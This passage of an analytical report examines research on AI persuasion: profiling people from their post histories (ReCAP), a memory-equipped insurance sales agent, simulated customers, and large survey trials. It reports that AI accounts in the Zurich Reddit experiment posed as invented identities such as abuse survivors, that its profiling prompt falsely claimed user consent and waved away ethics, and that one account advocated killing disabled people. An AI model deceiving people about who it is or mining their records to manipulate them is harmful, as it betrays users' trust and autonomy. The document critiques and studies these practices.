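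Suppose someone posts an opinion about healthcare policy. A language model trained for the purpose writes a question about something the post leaves out about its author. In the paper's example, the question is whether the user puts individual autonomy ahead of collective benefit in healthcare. A search program then finds the handful of the author's earlier posts and comments closest in meaning to that question, and another model, the profiler, condenses them into a short list of points about the author. Finally, the predictor, an unmodified language model, receives the list, the original opinion and one comment. Responding as the author, it answers yes or no to whether the comment would change the author's mind.

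One profile in the paper describes its author as someone who "values clarity and predictability in laws". The profiler is instructed to turn specific events into general traits, avoid direct quotations, and not speculate beyond what the passages support. Even so, the software automates the step that causes most of the harm in Dana's case, reading a principle into a record. Like a chatbot's running summary, a profile also gives her no original message to check.

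### Training on correct guesses

Nobody has labelled which of a person's old posts reveal what would persuade them, and the researchers couldn't ask thousands of Reddit users to do it, so they used the accuracy of the predictions as the training signal. The profiler writes 16 candidate profiles from random groups of a user's records. The researchers know which comments earned deltas, so they can check how well the predictor does with each profile. They then train the profiler to write profiles more like the ones that led to accurate predictions.

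They score single records in a similar way. Each record goes into three random groups of five, the profiler writes three profiles from each group, and the record's score depends on how well the predictor does with all nine profiles. The question-writing model then learns to write questions that bring up high-scoring records.

A record is therefore "useful" if it helps one particular language model predict correctly. Training doesn't test whether a profile is true of the person. Useful profiles will often be accurate, since an accurate description should help the model. But if an open-minded woman happens to receive 30 weak comments and rejects them all, a profile calling her stubborn would lead to 30 correct predictions.

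Some evidence suggests that the scores depend heavily on the model. When Park and colleagues scored the same records with three predictor models, the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.005 and 0.083. Any two models' lists of the five best records shared only about one record. If the scores mainly measured what moves the person, the three models should have agreed far more. Random noise in the scores may explain part of the disagreement, but that wouldn't make them a better guide to a person's character.

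### What a rise from 0.33 to 0.47 means

Only about 7% of the comments in the test data earned a delta, so a system that always answered "no" would be right 93% of the time and no use to anyone. The researchers instead report F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the comments picked by the system that really changed the author's mind. Recall is the share of all the mind-changing comments that the system picked. The formula is

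F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 10 comments out of 150 earned deltas. A system that picks 20 comments and is right about five has a precision of 25% and a recall of 50%, which gives an F1 of 0.33. If it is right about seven of the 20, precision is 35%, recall is 70%, and F1 is 0.47. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had an F1 of 0.33 without any history and 0.47 with the trained profiles, though other combinations of precision and recall would give the same scores. In this example, 13 of the better system's 20 picks changed nobody's mind.

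| Predictor | F1 without history | F1 with profile | AUC without history | AUC with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.37 | 0.38 | Not reported | Not reported |

AUC is the chance that the system ranks a randomly chosen successful comment above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Unlike F1, it doesn't depend on how readily the model answers "yes". Llama-3.3-70B's AUC rose by only three points, so much of its gain in F1 may come from answering "yes" at a better rate, and less from telling good arguments from bad ones. With three rival methods of summarizing people's histories, GPT-4o mini's F1 fell from 0.25 to around 0.1, while its AUC dropped by no more than about 0.03.

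GPT-5 gained almost nothing, but the researchers tested it with parts they had trained for GPT-4o mini, because retraining everything for GPT-5 would have cost about ten times as much. They expect a larger gain with full retraining, which is plausible but untested.

The summary seems to matter more than the search. With the trained profiler and randomly chosen records, Llama-3.3-70B still reached an F1 of 0.43. When the model instead received a user's latest 500 posts and comments without a summary, F1 fell to 0.26, below its score with no history.

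Profiles drawn from past writing also did better than demographic ones. Llama's AUC was 0.68 with these profiles and 0.66 when the software extracted only demographic details from the records it found. The latter was barely above the figure without any history. Trials of AI persuasion that gave the persuader only demographics may therefore have left out the more informative part of a person's file. But the difference is small, and it measures how well the model predicted responses rather than how well it persuaded people.

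ReCAP can also predict people's opinions. In a separate test, Park and colleagues used people's answers to some survey questions to predict their answers to others, and accuracy rose from 44% to 53%. A landlord's agent that inferred Dana's principles this way would still be wrong nearly half the time, and it couldn't identify which inferences were wrong.

### Predicting persuasion and doing it

The commenters on ChangeMyView were writing to strangers, and presumably few had read those strangers' old posts first. The study therefore shows that people's histories give some indication of which ordinary arguments they will accept, but not that quoting someone's history back at them works. The people being answered had also asked to be argued with, unlike a tenant who has just received a demand for £1,308.

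Park and colleagues state in their ethics section that the framework contains no mechanism for generating persuasive content. That is accurate, but anyone with a program that drafts messages could use a predictor like this to choose among them. Their introduction mentions a similar use in targeted marketing, where a language model might write several messages and someone needs to know which will work best on a given person. They also instruct the profiler to identify the traits most useful for persuading the author. Each prediction uses only about 3,400 tokens (words or pieces of words), or a few pages of text. Researchers at the University of Zurich did post AI-written comments on the same forum.

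Software can only choose the right argument if it can predict how the person will react, and language models aren't very good at predicting the reactions of ChangeMyView's users. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, took 3,016 pairs of replies from the forum. In each pair, only one reply had earned a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view. They asked eight models to play the person who wrote the original post, without any personal history, and judge each reply. The models were wrong about 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

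The models also made systematic mistakes. They favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, whereas the people who wrote the posts were more likely to change their minds over something new. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals, and they agreed with one another considerably more than with the people they were simulating. A persuader that picked its messages this way would tend to pick ones that work on language models, but not necessarily on people.

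### An insurance seller with a long memory

Kirti and colleagues' MERIT, described earlier, does write persuasive messages. Its customers are 60 invented people, each with a type such as "skeptical" or "budget-conscious", a dominant personality trait and an income level. Their 643 renewal conversations run from 2015 to 2025. Random events change the customers between renewals. One who loses a job becomes more sensitive to price, and one who has a bad experience with a claim becomes less trusting. Language models wrote most of the dialogue on both sides, but human annotators wrote some of the customers' lines and checked the conversations for plausibility.

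The agent has four kinds of memory and a library of past successes. To build the library, it wrote three possible replies at each turn of the earlier conversations, and GPT-5 chose the most persuasive one and explained why it worked. In a similar situation with the same customer, the agent looks up eight of these explanations.

| Part of the system | What it stores | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
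| Session memory | A summary of each conversation, the customer's profile, and whether the agent persuaded them | 2.24 |
| Latent persuasion memory | Running estimates of the customer's trust, price sensitivity, readiness to decide and response to different appeals | 2.56 |
| Strategy-outcome memory | A weight for each persuasion strategy, which rises if the customer seems close to a decision after the agent uses it | 2.57 |
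| Concession memory | The offers and counter-offers in each year's bargaining, and a summary of which concessions worked | 2.54 |
| Experience library | The replies GPT-5 preferred for that customer, with its reasons | 2.56 |

The complete system scored 4.10 out of 5 on this measure of persuasive appeal. The small model that wrote the replies scored about 3.2 with no added memory or library, and removing any single part from the complete system brought its score below that. Kirti and colleagues call this a fall to "near-baseline" performance and conclude that the parts depend strongly on one another. But it would be strange if four memories and a library made the model worse unless all of them were present. Perhaps the incomplete versions confused a small model, but the paper offers no explanation.

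With a much stronger model, GLM-5.1, the complete system scored 4.74, while a rival method that only keeps a running summary of earlier conversations scored 4.68. If a plain summary does nearly as well, a company could get most of the benefit without MERIT's elaborate memory.

Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how persuasive the agent was, but it also decided what the simulated customers wanted to do next and wrote their replies. It might well favour the kind of message that works on the customers it writes. Three human annotators also preferred MERIT to the running-summary method on the small model. In 75 comparisons, they thought MERIT made more progress towards a sale in 51 and less in 15. But they were judging someone else's conversation, not deciding whether to pay a premium themselves.

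The concession memory still suggests a way to use old records without making an argument. In an insurance negotiation, many of the concessions are the seller's own discounts. If the log shows that a customer asked for 15% off last year and settled for 5%, the agent can open with a small discount this year and never mention last year. Dana's landlord could do the same, asking for 9% because she paid 6% without protest. Her payment may be a fair guide to what she will put up with, even though it doesn't commit her to anything. She would find this harder to answer than an accusation of hypocrisy, because the landlord has made no argument for her to dispute.

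### Simulated customers are too patient

The customers in MERIT's data accepted the agent's offer in 70% to 83% of conversations, depending on the year. Real people may accept less often. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, had access to 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen stopped real conversations partway through, asked a language model to write the customer's next message, and compared it with the customer's actual message.

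The simulated messages showed about the right level of interest for people who went on to pay, but too much for people who never did. Non-buyers expressed resistance in 25% of their real messages but in only 13.5% of the simulated ones. Real non-buyers say they are busy and then stop answering, whereas simulated ones ask about the price. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers kept considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones, so simulation would overstate how well pressure works. Telling the model it could lose interest made the simulated customers less keen on average, but the effect was mostly on those whose real counterparts had bought.

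Walking away is one of the best responses to a consistency trap, because someone who stops replying concedes nothing. A simulation in which the target always stays to discuss the charge of hypocrisy would leave out that response.

Some simulators imitate real users better than others. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed something the user said. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Another GPT-based simulator and two Claude-based ones behaved much more like real users, so researchers need to check the simulator they are using.

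A persuasion method's measured success rate can vary several-fold depending on which model plays the target and judges the outcome. Zhuang and colleagues tested three methods on invented people with detailed life histories, always using DeepSeek to write the messages. The best method succeeded 49% of the time when GPT-5 nano played the target and judged the outcome, 37% when DeepSeek did, and 10% when a Qwen model did. The same method had succeeded 81% to 100% of the time on three older tests. Their test used fuller backgrounds than the older ones and counted a success only if the target accepted with no conditions left, so it isn't clear which change made persuasion harder.

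### The lab technician who should know better

None of these tests shows a model confronting someone with their own past, but *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes a conversation that comes fairly close. The benchmark tests how well language models persuade simulated clients in debates, counselling sessions and everyday requests for favours. In one debate, a client inspired by the philosopher Alan Watts argues that we are all putting on a show for our own amusement and can trust the universe to have our best interests at heart. When GPT-5.1 challenges this, the client admits that the idea can't be tested and adds, "I'm a lab tech; I'm used to models you can test."

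GPT-5.1 picks up on this and replies that the client already knows from lab work that good models are "constrained by data". It suggests keeping the Watts story as a way of coping, but not as a description of reality. The client gives in, saying, "As someone who works with data all day, I should know better".

By the standards of argumentation theory, this is mostly fair. The client had mentioned the job in the same discussion, stated the principle about testable models, and already said that the problem was bothering them. GPT-5.1 also offered a way out that let the client keep what was valuable in the belief. It would have been a trap if the model had found the job on an old profile page and announced that no honest scientist could hold such a view. But a consistency trap relies on the reaction "I should know better," and one remark about a job was enough to produce it, at least in a simulated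 client.

In the main tests, the persuaders couldn't see the clients' profiles. When the researchers reran the debates and let them see the profiles, scores for persuasive effect rose by an average of 18% across ten models. In tests with two of the models, the profile of a very different person helped little or not at all, so accuracy seems to matter. However, the profiles list details such as education, occupation, hobbies, political views and manner of speaking, not what the client has done or promised. One model, DeepSeek-v3.2, played every client and did all the scoring. As a check, Han and colleagues had five people hold 50 conversations with a persuader, then compared these with conversations between the same persuader and simulated versions of those people. The two sets of scores for persuasive effect had a moderate correlation of 0.45.

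Appeals to consistency may be fairly common in what language models write. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) examined 28 chatbot replies about changing religion and found appeals to commitment or consistency in 23 of them. The appeals were mild, and typically the chatbot described exploring a new faith as a continuation of the user's existing values or encouraged a small first step such as attending a service. This is closer to asking for a small commitment than to accusing someone of inconsistency, but it does use people's existing beliefs to persuade them.

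### What a search of 784 records will find

The lab technician volunteered one fact, but a persuader with someone's whole archive can choose from hundreds. In Park and colleagues' data, each opinion post came with an average history of 784 earlier posts and comments.

Suppose a persuader has picked its demand without knowing anything about the target. Suppose too that each record has a 1% chance of being readable as support for that demand, a figure chosen only for the example. The expected number of usable records is 784 × 0.01, or about eight. If the records are independent, so that finding one usable doesn't make any other more or less likely to be usable, then the chance that none of them will do is 0.99^784, or about 0.04%. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

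1 − 0.99^784 ≈ 99.96%.

The chance of finding at least three, the number that Dana's agent quoted, is about 98%.

Finding such a record is therefore very weak evidence of a real inconsistency. A discovery supports an accusation only to the extent that it is more likely when the accusation is true than when it is false. Here the search would succeed for 99.96% of people who have never contradicted themselves, and for at most 100% of people who have. Finding a usable quotation therefore multiplies the odds that someone has been inconsistent by at most 1.0004.

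Independence is a strong assumption, because people write several posts about the same thing in the same mood. In an extreme case, the 784 records would come from eight long threads, each either entirely usable or entirely unusable. The expected number of usable records would still be about eight, but the chance of finding any would fall to about 8%. Real archives presumably fall between this case and full independence.

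The average is also misleading, because a few people write an enormous amount. The longest history in the data has 19,583 records, while the median in each part of the dataset is between 57 and 71. With 60 records and the same 1% chance per record, the search succeeds about 45% of the time. For that more typical user, a successful search could roughly double the odds of a real inconsistency, which is some evidence but not proof. But a persuader that can reword its demand or accept a looser reading of an old post raises the 1% chance, which weakens that evidence.

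Knowing how many of a person's records fall on each side of a question would be more informative. If Dana has written 30 messages about rent increases and objected in 28 of them, the other two look more like exceptions than her real view. The agent's selection leaves out that count.

A target who knows that the agent is selecting from their history can allow for it, but may still be misled. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) models a manipulator who makes some of a person's memories easier to recall than others. The person knows this and corrects for it perfectly. The manipulation backfires on someone with few memories, because they recall little in favour of a claim even with help, and they take that as evidence against it. But someone with many memories can become extremely confident of something false. Leung also applies the model to a monopoly seller, which manipulates what buyers remember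 when its price is high. Being able to do this makes it profitable to charge even more.

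## The University of Zurich's secret experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, AI-run accounts argued with users of ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum that also supplied the data for ReCAP. The users thought they were talking to other people. For some posts, software first read the poster's Reddit history and tried to work out who they were.

In this experiment, the persuader had access to the records of real people who could ignore it or say it was wrong. But the software discarded nearly everything it read. The researchers, who have kept their names private, described the experiment in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract of a few pages, and never published a full paper.

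### Sixteen drafts for every post

Direct replies to a post on ChangeMyView must challenge some part of it. A reply can earn a delta, the forum's mark for a changed view, even if the change is small. In one exchange the researchers reproduce, someone argues for paying teachers more in subjects with shortages, then gives a delta to a commenter who suggests raising every teacher's pay.

The researchers used a language model to filter out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, because some of the models writing the replies had no information about those events. They then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the title and text of the post. In the personalized condition, another model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation,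 and the writing models received these guesses along with the post. In the community-aligned condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had further trained on comments awarded deltas before the experiment.

The software wrote 16 replies to each post. A language model then chose one in a knockout tournament, comparing two replies at a time. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and one of the accounts posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes. The tournament may not have helped much, because the language models that Chen, Chen and Li tested were poor at judging which replies had earned deltas.

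### A difference of about two deltas

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped those that later disappeared from the forum, which left 478. Each confidence interval in the table is the range of true rates that fits the data reasonably well. The last column compares each condition with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment.

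| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among frequent commenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 99th |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 98th |
| Community-aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 88th |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | Not applicable |

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* has the heading "Personalized AI showed the highest persuasive power". Its lead was 1.2 percentage points. The researchers don't give the size of each group, but if each had about 160 posts, that lead is about two deltas.

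A difference of two deltas could easily be luck. With groups of that size, the results are compatible with anything from a 7-point drop in the success rate due to personalization to a 9-point rise. An experiment this small would usually miss anything less than a rise from 17% to about 30%. The researchers would have needed roughly 16,000 posts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 1.2 points. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether mining people's histories helped.

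The guesses might have added little if many of them were wrong, and the researchers don't report how often they were right. People also tend to reveal something about themselves when they explain an opinion, so the generic models may have had some personal information anyway.

The community-aligned replies, which came from a model trained on winning comments, earned deltas about half as often as the generic ones. The training seems to have made the replies less persuasive, but the difference may have another cause, because those replies all came from one model, whereas the other two conditions used three.

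### Is 17% really six times better than people?

More than half of the posts the accounts replied to later dropped out of the analysis. If people who hadn't changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posts would make the AI look more persuasive than it was. In the worst case, where none of the missing posts produced a delta, the success rate across all three conditions would fall from about 15% to under 7%. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, which includes comments outside the final analysis. Both figures are well above the human baseline of 2.7%, though the researchers don't say whether that baseline also left out deleted posts.

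The baseline favored the humans in one respect, because it counted only direct replies to a post and credited a commenter with a delta if the poster awarded one anywhere in the discussion that followed. The researchers also report that the AI's advantage remained after they adjusted for how quickly each comment appeared. However, The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) points out that the comparison assumes none of the supposedly human commenters were using AI.

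A bigger problem is that the AI accounts could lie about who they were. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes an instruction from the researchers' plans that ruled out lying about facts but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences". One account made up a Hispanic wife with parents from El Salvador and explained how her relatives felt about immigration. Willison suggests that the experiment may only show that debaters who can invent a life story do better than those who stick to their own, whether or not they are AI.

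Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. In 43% of them, the account falsely claimed an identity, such as being a lawyer, an immigrant or a survivor of abuse, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. If only about a third of the comments were personalized, the false identities must have appeared in the other conditions too, although The Decoder suggests that they were part of the personalized condition. So if personal history helped to persuade users, it may often have been a history that the AI had invented for itself.

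The setting also helped. People post on ChangeMyView to hear the other side, and the forum rewards them socially for admitting they have changed their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested a chatbot that quietly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. The Reddit accounts hid that they were AI, but everyone could see that they were trying to change the poster's mind, so the experiment was closer to Kalla's open conversation than to the hidden persuasion.

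### A hundred posts boiled down to five labels

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions for the model that read people's histories. The model could classify a person's political orientation as progressive, conservative, centrist or unknown, and their age as one of six bands or unknown. The instructions also falsely stated that the users had consented, and told the model it needn't worry about ethics or privacy.

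If the software had processed Dana's posts, it might have described her as a progressive woman aged 25 to 34 living in England. A persuader could use that profile to decide whether to write to her about insulation, but not to hold her to anything she had said, because it would omit her review and her post about honouring agreements. Even ReCAP's profiles keep some account of what a person values.

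The abstract describes no condition in which the AI confronted people with their own past statements. The models that wrote the replies were designed to receive only the labels, not the posts behind them, so they had no old remarks to quote. Journalists, the moderators, and Jaidka and Ahmed reproduced some of the comments, and none of these cites anything a user had written in an earlier discussion. But they are a small sample, and Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis can't rule out such quotations because it had no category for them.

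Jaidka and Ahmed found that 46% of the comments referred to identity traits such as age, religion or politics. Some of the examples only mention a group, such as teenagers or American tourists, so the figure doesn't measure how often the accounts told people about their own traits. The archive also doesn't show which condition a comment came from.

A few comments did appeal to consistency in a looser way. In one, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the AI objected to generalizing about whole groups, calling this "exactly what progressivism is supposed to fight against". If the poster was a progressive, the AI was asking them to live up to a political label, though not to anything they had personally said or done. In another, the AI told a poster that their view amounted to a kind of intellectual aristocracy and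 went against the principles of democracy. It was reading a principle into the poster's statement, as Dana's agent reads one into her payment. But the poster had just put that view forward for criticism, and could immediately say that the AI had misunderstood it.

The archive's 1,532 comments are also spread over 1,515 threads, so an account almost never came back with a second argument after the poster had answered the first. The experiment therefore didn't test what happens when a persuader has another record from the target's past ready for each objection.

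### What the ethics committee had advised

According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, a researcher at the University of Zurich brought the plan to a faculty ethics committee in April 2024, as one of four proposed studies. The committee considered the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. This advice wasn't binding. ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI-written comments, but the researchers went ahead without telling the users, the moderators or Reddit.

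The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, then informed the forum's users on 26 April in a post, the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025). They wrote that they would have refused permission if anyone had asked. They also accused the researchers of switching from the values-based arguments the ethics committee had reviewed to personalized ones without consulting it again.

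The university at first defended the project's value. It gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", said the company was preparing formal legal demands, and announced that it had banned all the accounts. Within days, the university said the researchers had decided on their own not to publish.

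The researchers later offered a "full and deeply felt apology". The university told Swissinfo that the researchers were responsible, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards. The researchers had maintained that the committee approved their approach.

### Did it have to be secret?

The researchers' defence deserves consideration because their question matters. In comments quoted by The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025), they told Reddit users that earlier studies had mostly paid people to take part in artificial settings. People may behave differently when they know an AI is trying to persuade them, and a real manipulator wouldn't ask for consent. The researchers also noted that people come to ChangeMyView to hear opposing arguments, and that the experiment's accounts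 posted only 10 to 15 comments a day on a forum that averages about 7,000.

The moderators replied that OpenAI had recently studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. A copy is only a partial substitute, because it can't show whether a live poster would have changed their mind. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) found in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* that a bot could affect a discussion even when people knew it was AI, but they measured the variety of arguments, not changes of opinion. So the researchers behind the Reddit experiment were probably right that they couldn't have run it openly.

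The researchers' argument might justify hiding that the comments came from AI, but it doesn't explain why an account had to pose as a survivor of statutory rape, or as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These false identities also made the results harder to interpret. The users had invited arguments from other people, which is what the forum had promised them.

The checks for harmful content don't seem to have worked as described either. The researchers said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder reports that one account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

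Other researchers were mostly scathing. The Atlantic's headline quoted the judgment of Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research warned that companies use such scandals as an excuse to restrict independent research, while they experiment on their own users with less oversight.

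Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told The Washington Post that he felt violated but believed the researchers meant well. One of the researchers wrote to a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats.

### What has happened since

As of December 2026, neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced the outcome of the legal demands or the internal investigation. Zurich's data protection commissioner told Swissinfo in 2025 that the profiling of users concerned her, but she had not opened a formal investigation at the time.

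The researchers started with 34 accounts. Within two weeks, Reddit had shadow-banned 21 of them, meaning that other users could no longer see their posts. The other 13 went on posting for months, and according to the researchers, no user ever suggested that AI had written the comments. Reddit told Research Live that it had since improved its automated detection (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). But Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) reports that Reddit still asks for proof that a person is behind an account only when it already suspects a bot.

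## Survey trials of what personal information adds to AI persuasion

The Zurich experiment was too small to show whether an AI persuades people better when it knows something about them. Survey trials can be much larger, because researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot. Participants usually rate how much they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, talk to an AI instructed to change their mind, and rate the statement again. The usual measure is the percentage-point shift, which is how far the average rating moves compared with a control group.

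Earlier trials had already produced mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 tailored political messages using up to nine personal attributes. On average, the tailored messages worked no better than a well-written generic one. In another experiment, GPT-4 discussed a conspiracy theory that each participant believed, and belief fell by about 21%. The survey counts both as personalization, but GPT-4 was given facts about the readers in the first experiment and the participants' own beliefs in the second. Readers of any of these trials should therefore first check what the researchers told the AI.

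### Six facts about a debating opponent

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 2025) had 900 Americans hold short online debates against either another participant or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Everyone argued for a randomly assigned side and rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. In half of the conditions, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and the researchers told GPT-4 to use these facts "astutely".

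GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had personal information about the people it debated. Their odds of ending up in closer agreement with their opponent were 81% higher than those of people who debated a human without such information. When these two kinds of opponent weren't equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time. When GPT-4 lacked the information, the odds of closer agreement were 22% higher than with a human, a difference that could easily be chance. Humans who had the information did no better than humans who didn't.

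But the 81% figure compares an AI with a human. Comparing GPT-4 with the six facts to GPT-4 without them shows what the facts added. Dividing the first odds ratio by the second gives 1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49, or 49% higher odds with the facts. The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, with a P value of 0.04 (the chance of a difference at least this large if the facts did nothing).

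In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi and colleagues corrected a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07, and the data fit anything from 3% lower odds to 128% higher. They now accept that this comparison can't show that the personal facts gave GPT-4 an extra advantage.

The facts may still have helped. Each of the two groups had only 150 debates, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. If the facts did help, it isn't clear how. GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with and without them, and Salvi and colleagues suspect that they changed which issues it raised.

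The set-up also gave GPT-4 almost no chance to use a consistency trap, such as telling someone "but you said the opposite last year". The researchers told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and not to address its opponent directly unless the opponent did so first. The participants were paid survey-takers from Prolific, and some were defending a view they didn't hold, so they had little reason to mind conceding.

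### Nearly 77,000 people and less than half a point

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three much larger experiments, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried three ways of personalizing the AI's messages.

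The simplest method was to give the AI each person's starting rating and their written explanation of it. In the second experiment, the researchers also trained models on earlier persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal information. This included the rating and explanation, the person's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge and trust in AI, how sure they were of their opinion, and how much the issue mattered to them. The third method used a separate "reward model", which predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 draft replies would be and picked the one with the highest prediction. In half of the conversations, the reward model could use the same personal information.

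Personal information added 0.43 points to the shift on average (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), less than several other changes did. None of the methods added more than one point. The accepted version of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* reports an average shift of 8.5 points without personal information, so having it made the AI about 5% more persuasive.

| What the researchers changed | Points added |
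|---|---|
| Giving the AI information about the person | 0.43 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model (an estimate) | 1.59 |
| Telling the AI to use facts and evidence, compared with only telling it to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Letting a reward model choose each reply, for openly available models | 2.32 |
| Replacing one version of GPT-4o with a newer one | 3.50 |

These gains come from different comparisons, so they can't simply be added together. For instance, the reward model added only 0.63 points to models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively.

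The instruction to use facts worked by making the AI give more checkable claims. With it, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions. Across the instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of additional persuasion. The instruction to use facts also lowered the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that fact-checking software rated as accurate, from 78% to 62%.

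Two of the other strategies tested are closer to a consistency trap, because they start from what the person already thinks. In moral reframing, the AI presents a policy as an expression of the audience's core values. In deep canvassing, it draws out the person's views at length before it argues. Both did significantly worse than telling the AI to be as persuasive as it could. So starting from someone's own values doesn't automatically make an argument stronger, though neither strategy involves telling people that they would be hypocrites to refuse.

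### Why the two trials seemed to disagree

The correction removed much of the disagreement. Salvi and colleagues no longer report a statistically significant effect of personal information, and their remaining estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with a small effect. Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 points would be about a sixtieth of one step on Salvi and colleagues' five-step scale, which is too small for a comparison between two groups of 150 debates to detect.

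The headline figures also had different baselines. The 81% was the improvement of an AI with personal facts over a human without them, whereas the 0.43 points was the improvement of an AI with personal information over an AI without it.

The difference between the two studies could still be real. People usually explain what they think in conversation, so the AI learns much of what it needs along the way. Salvi's participants were arguing for a side they hadn't chosen, so GPT-4 could learn less about their real opinions from what they wrote, and a few demographic facts might have helped it more. Nobody has tested this explanation. The larger study is the better guide for political opinions, and it suggests that survey answers about a person add a little to an AI's persuasiveness.

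Neither result establishes what a current system could do with a file of personal information. The most advanced models in these two studies, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, date from early 2025, and newer ones may be better at working out which facts matter.

### The elite debaters and the word limit

If an AI doesn't need to know much about people to persuade them, something else must make it persuasive. To find out what, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared recent models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

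Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see which of their old conversations had changed people's minds, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

In the first round, the debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took around 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

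The limits also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

This suggests that the effect came from the volume of information rather than any special insight into the person. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Under the limits, their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100, while their sense of being understood fell by about 7. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, open questions or their partner's values did no better than those who relied on facts.

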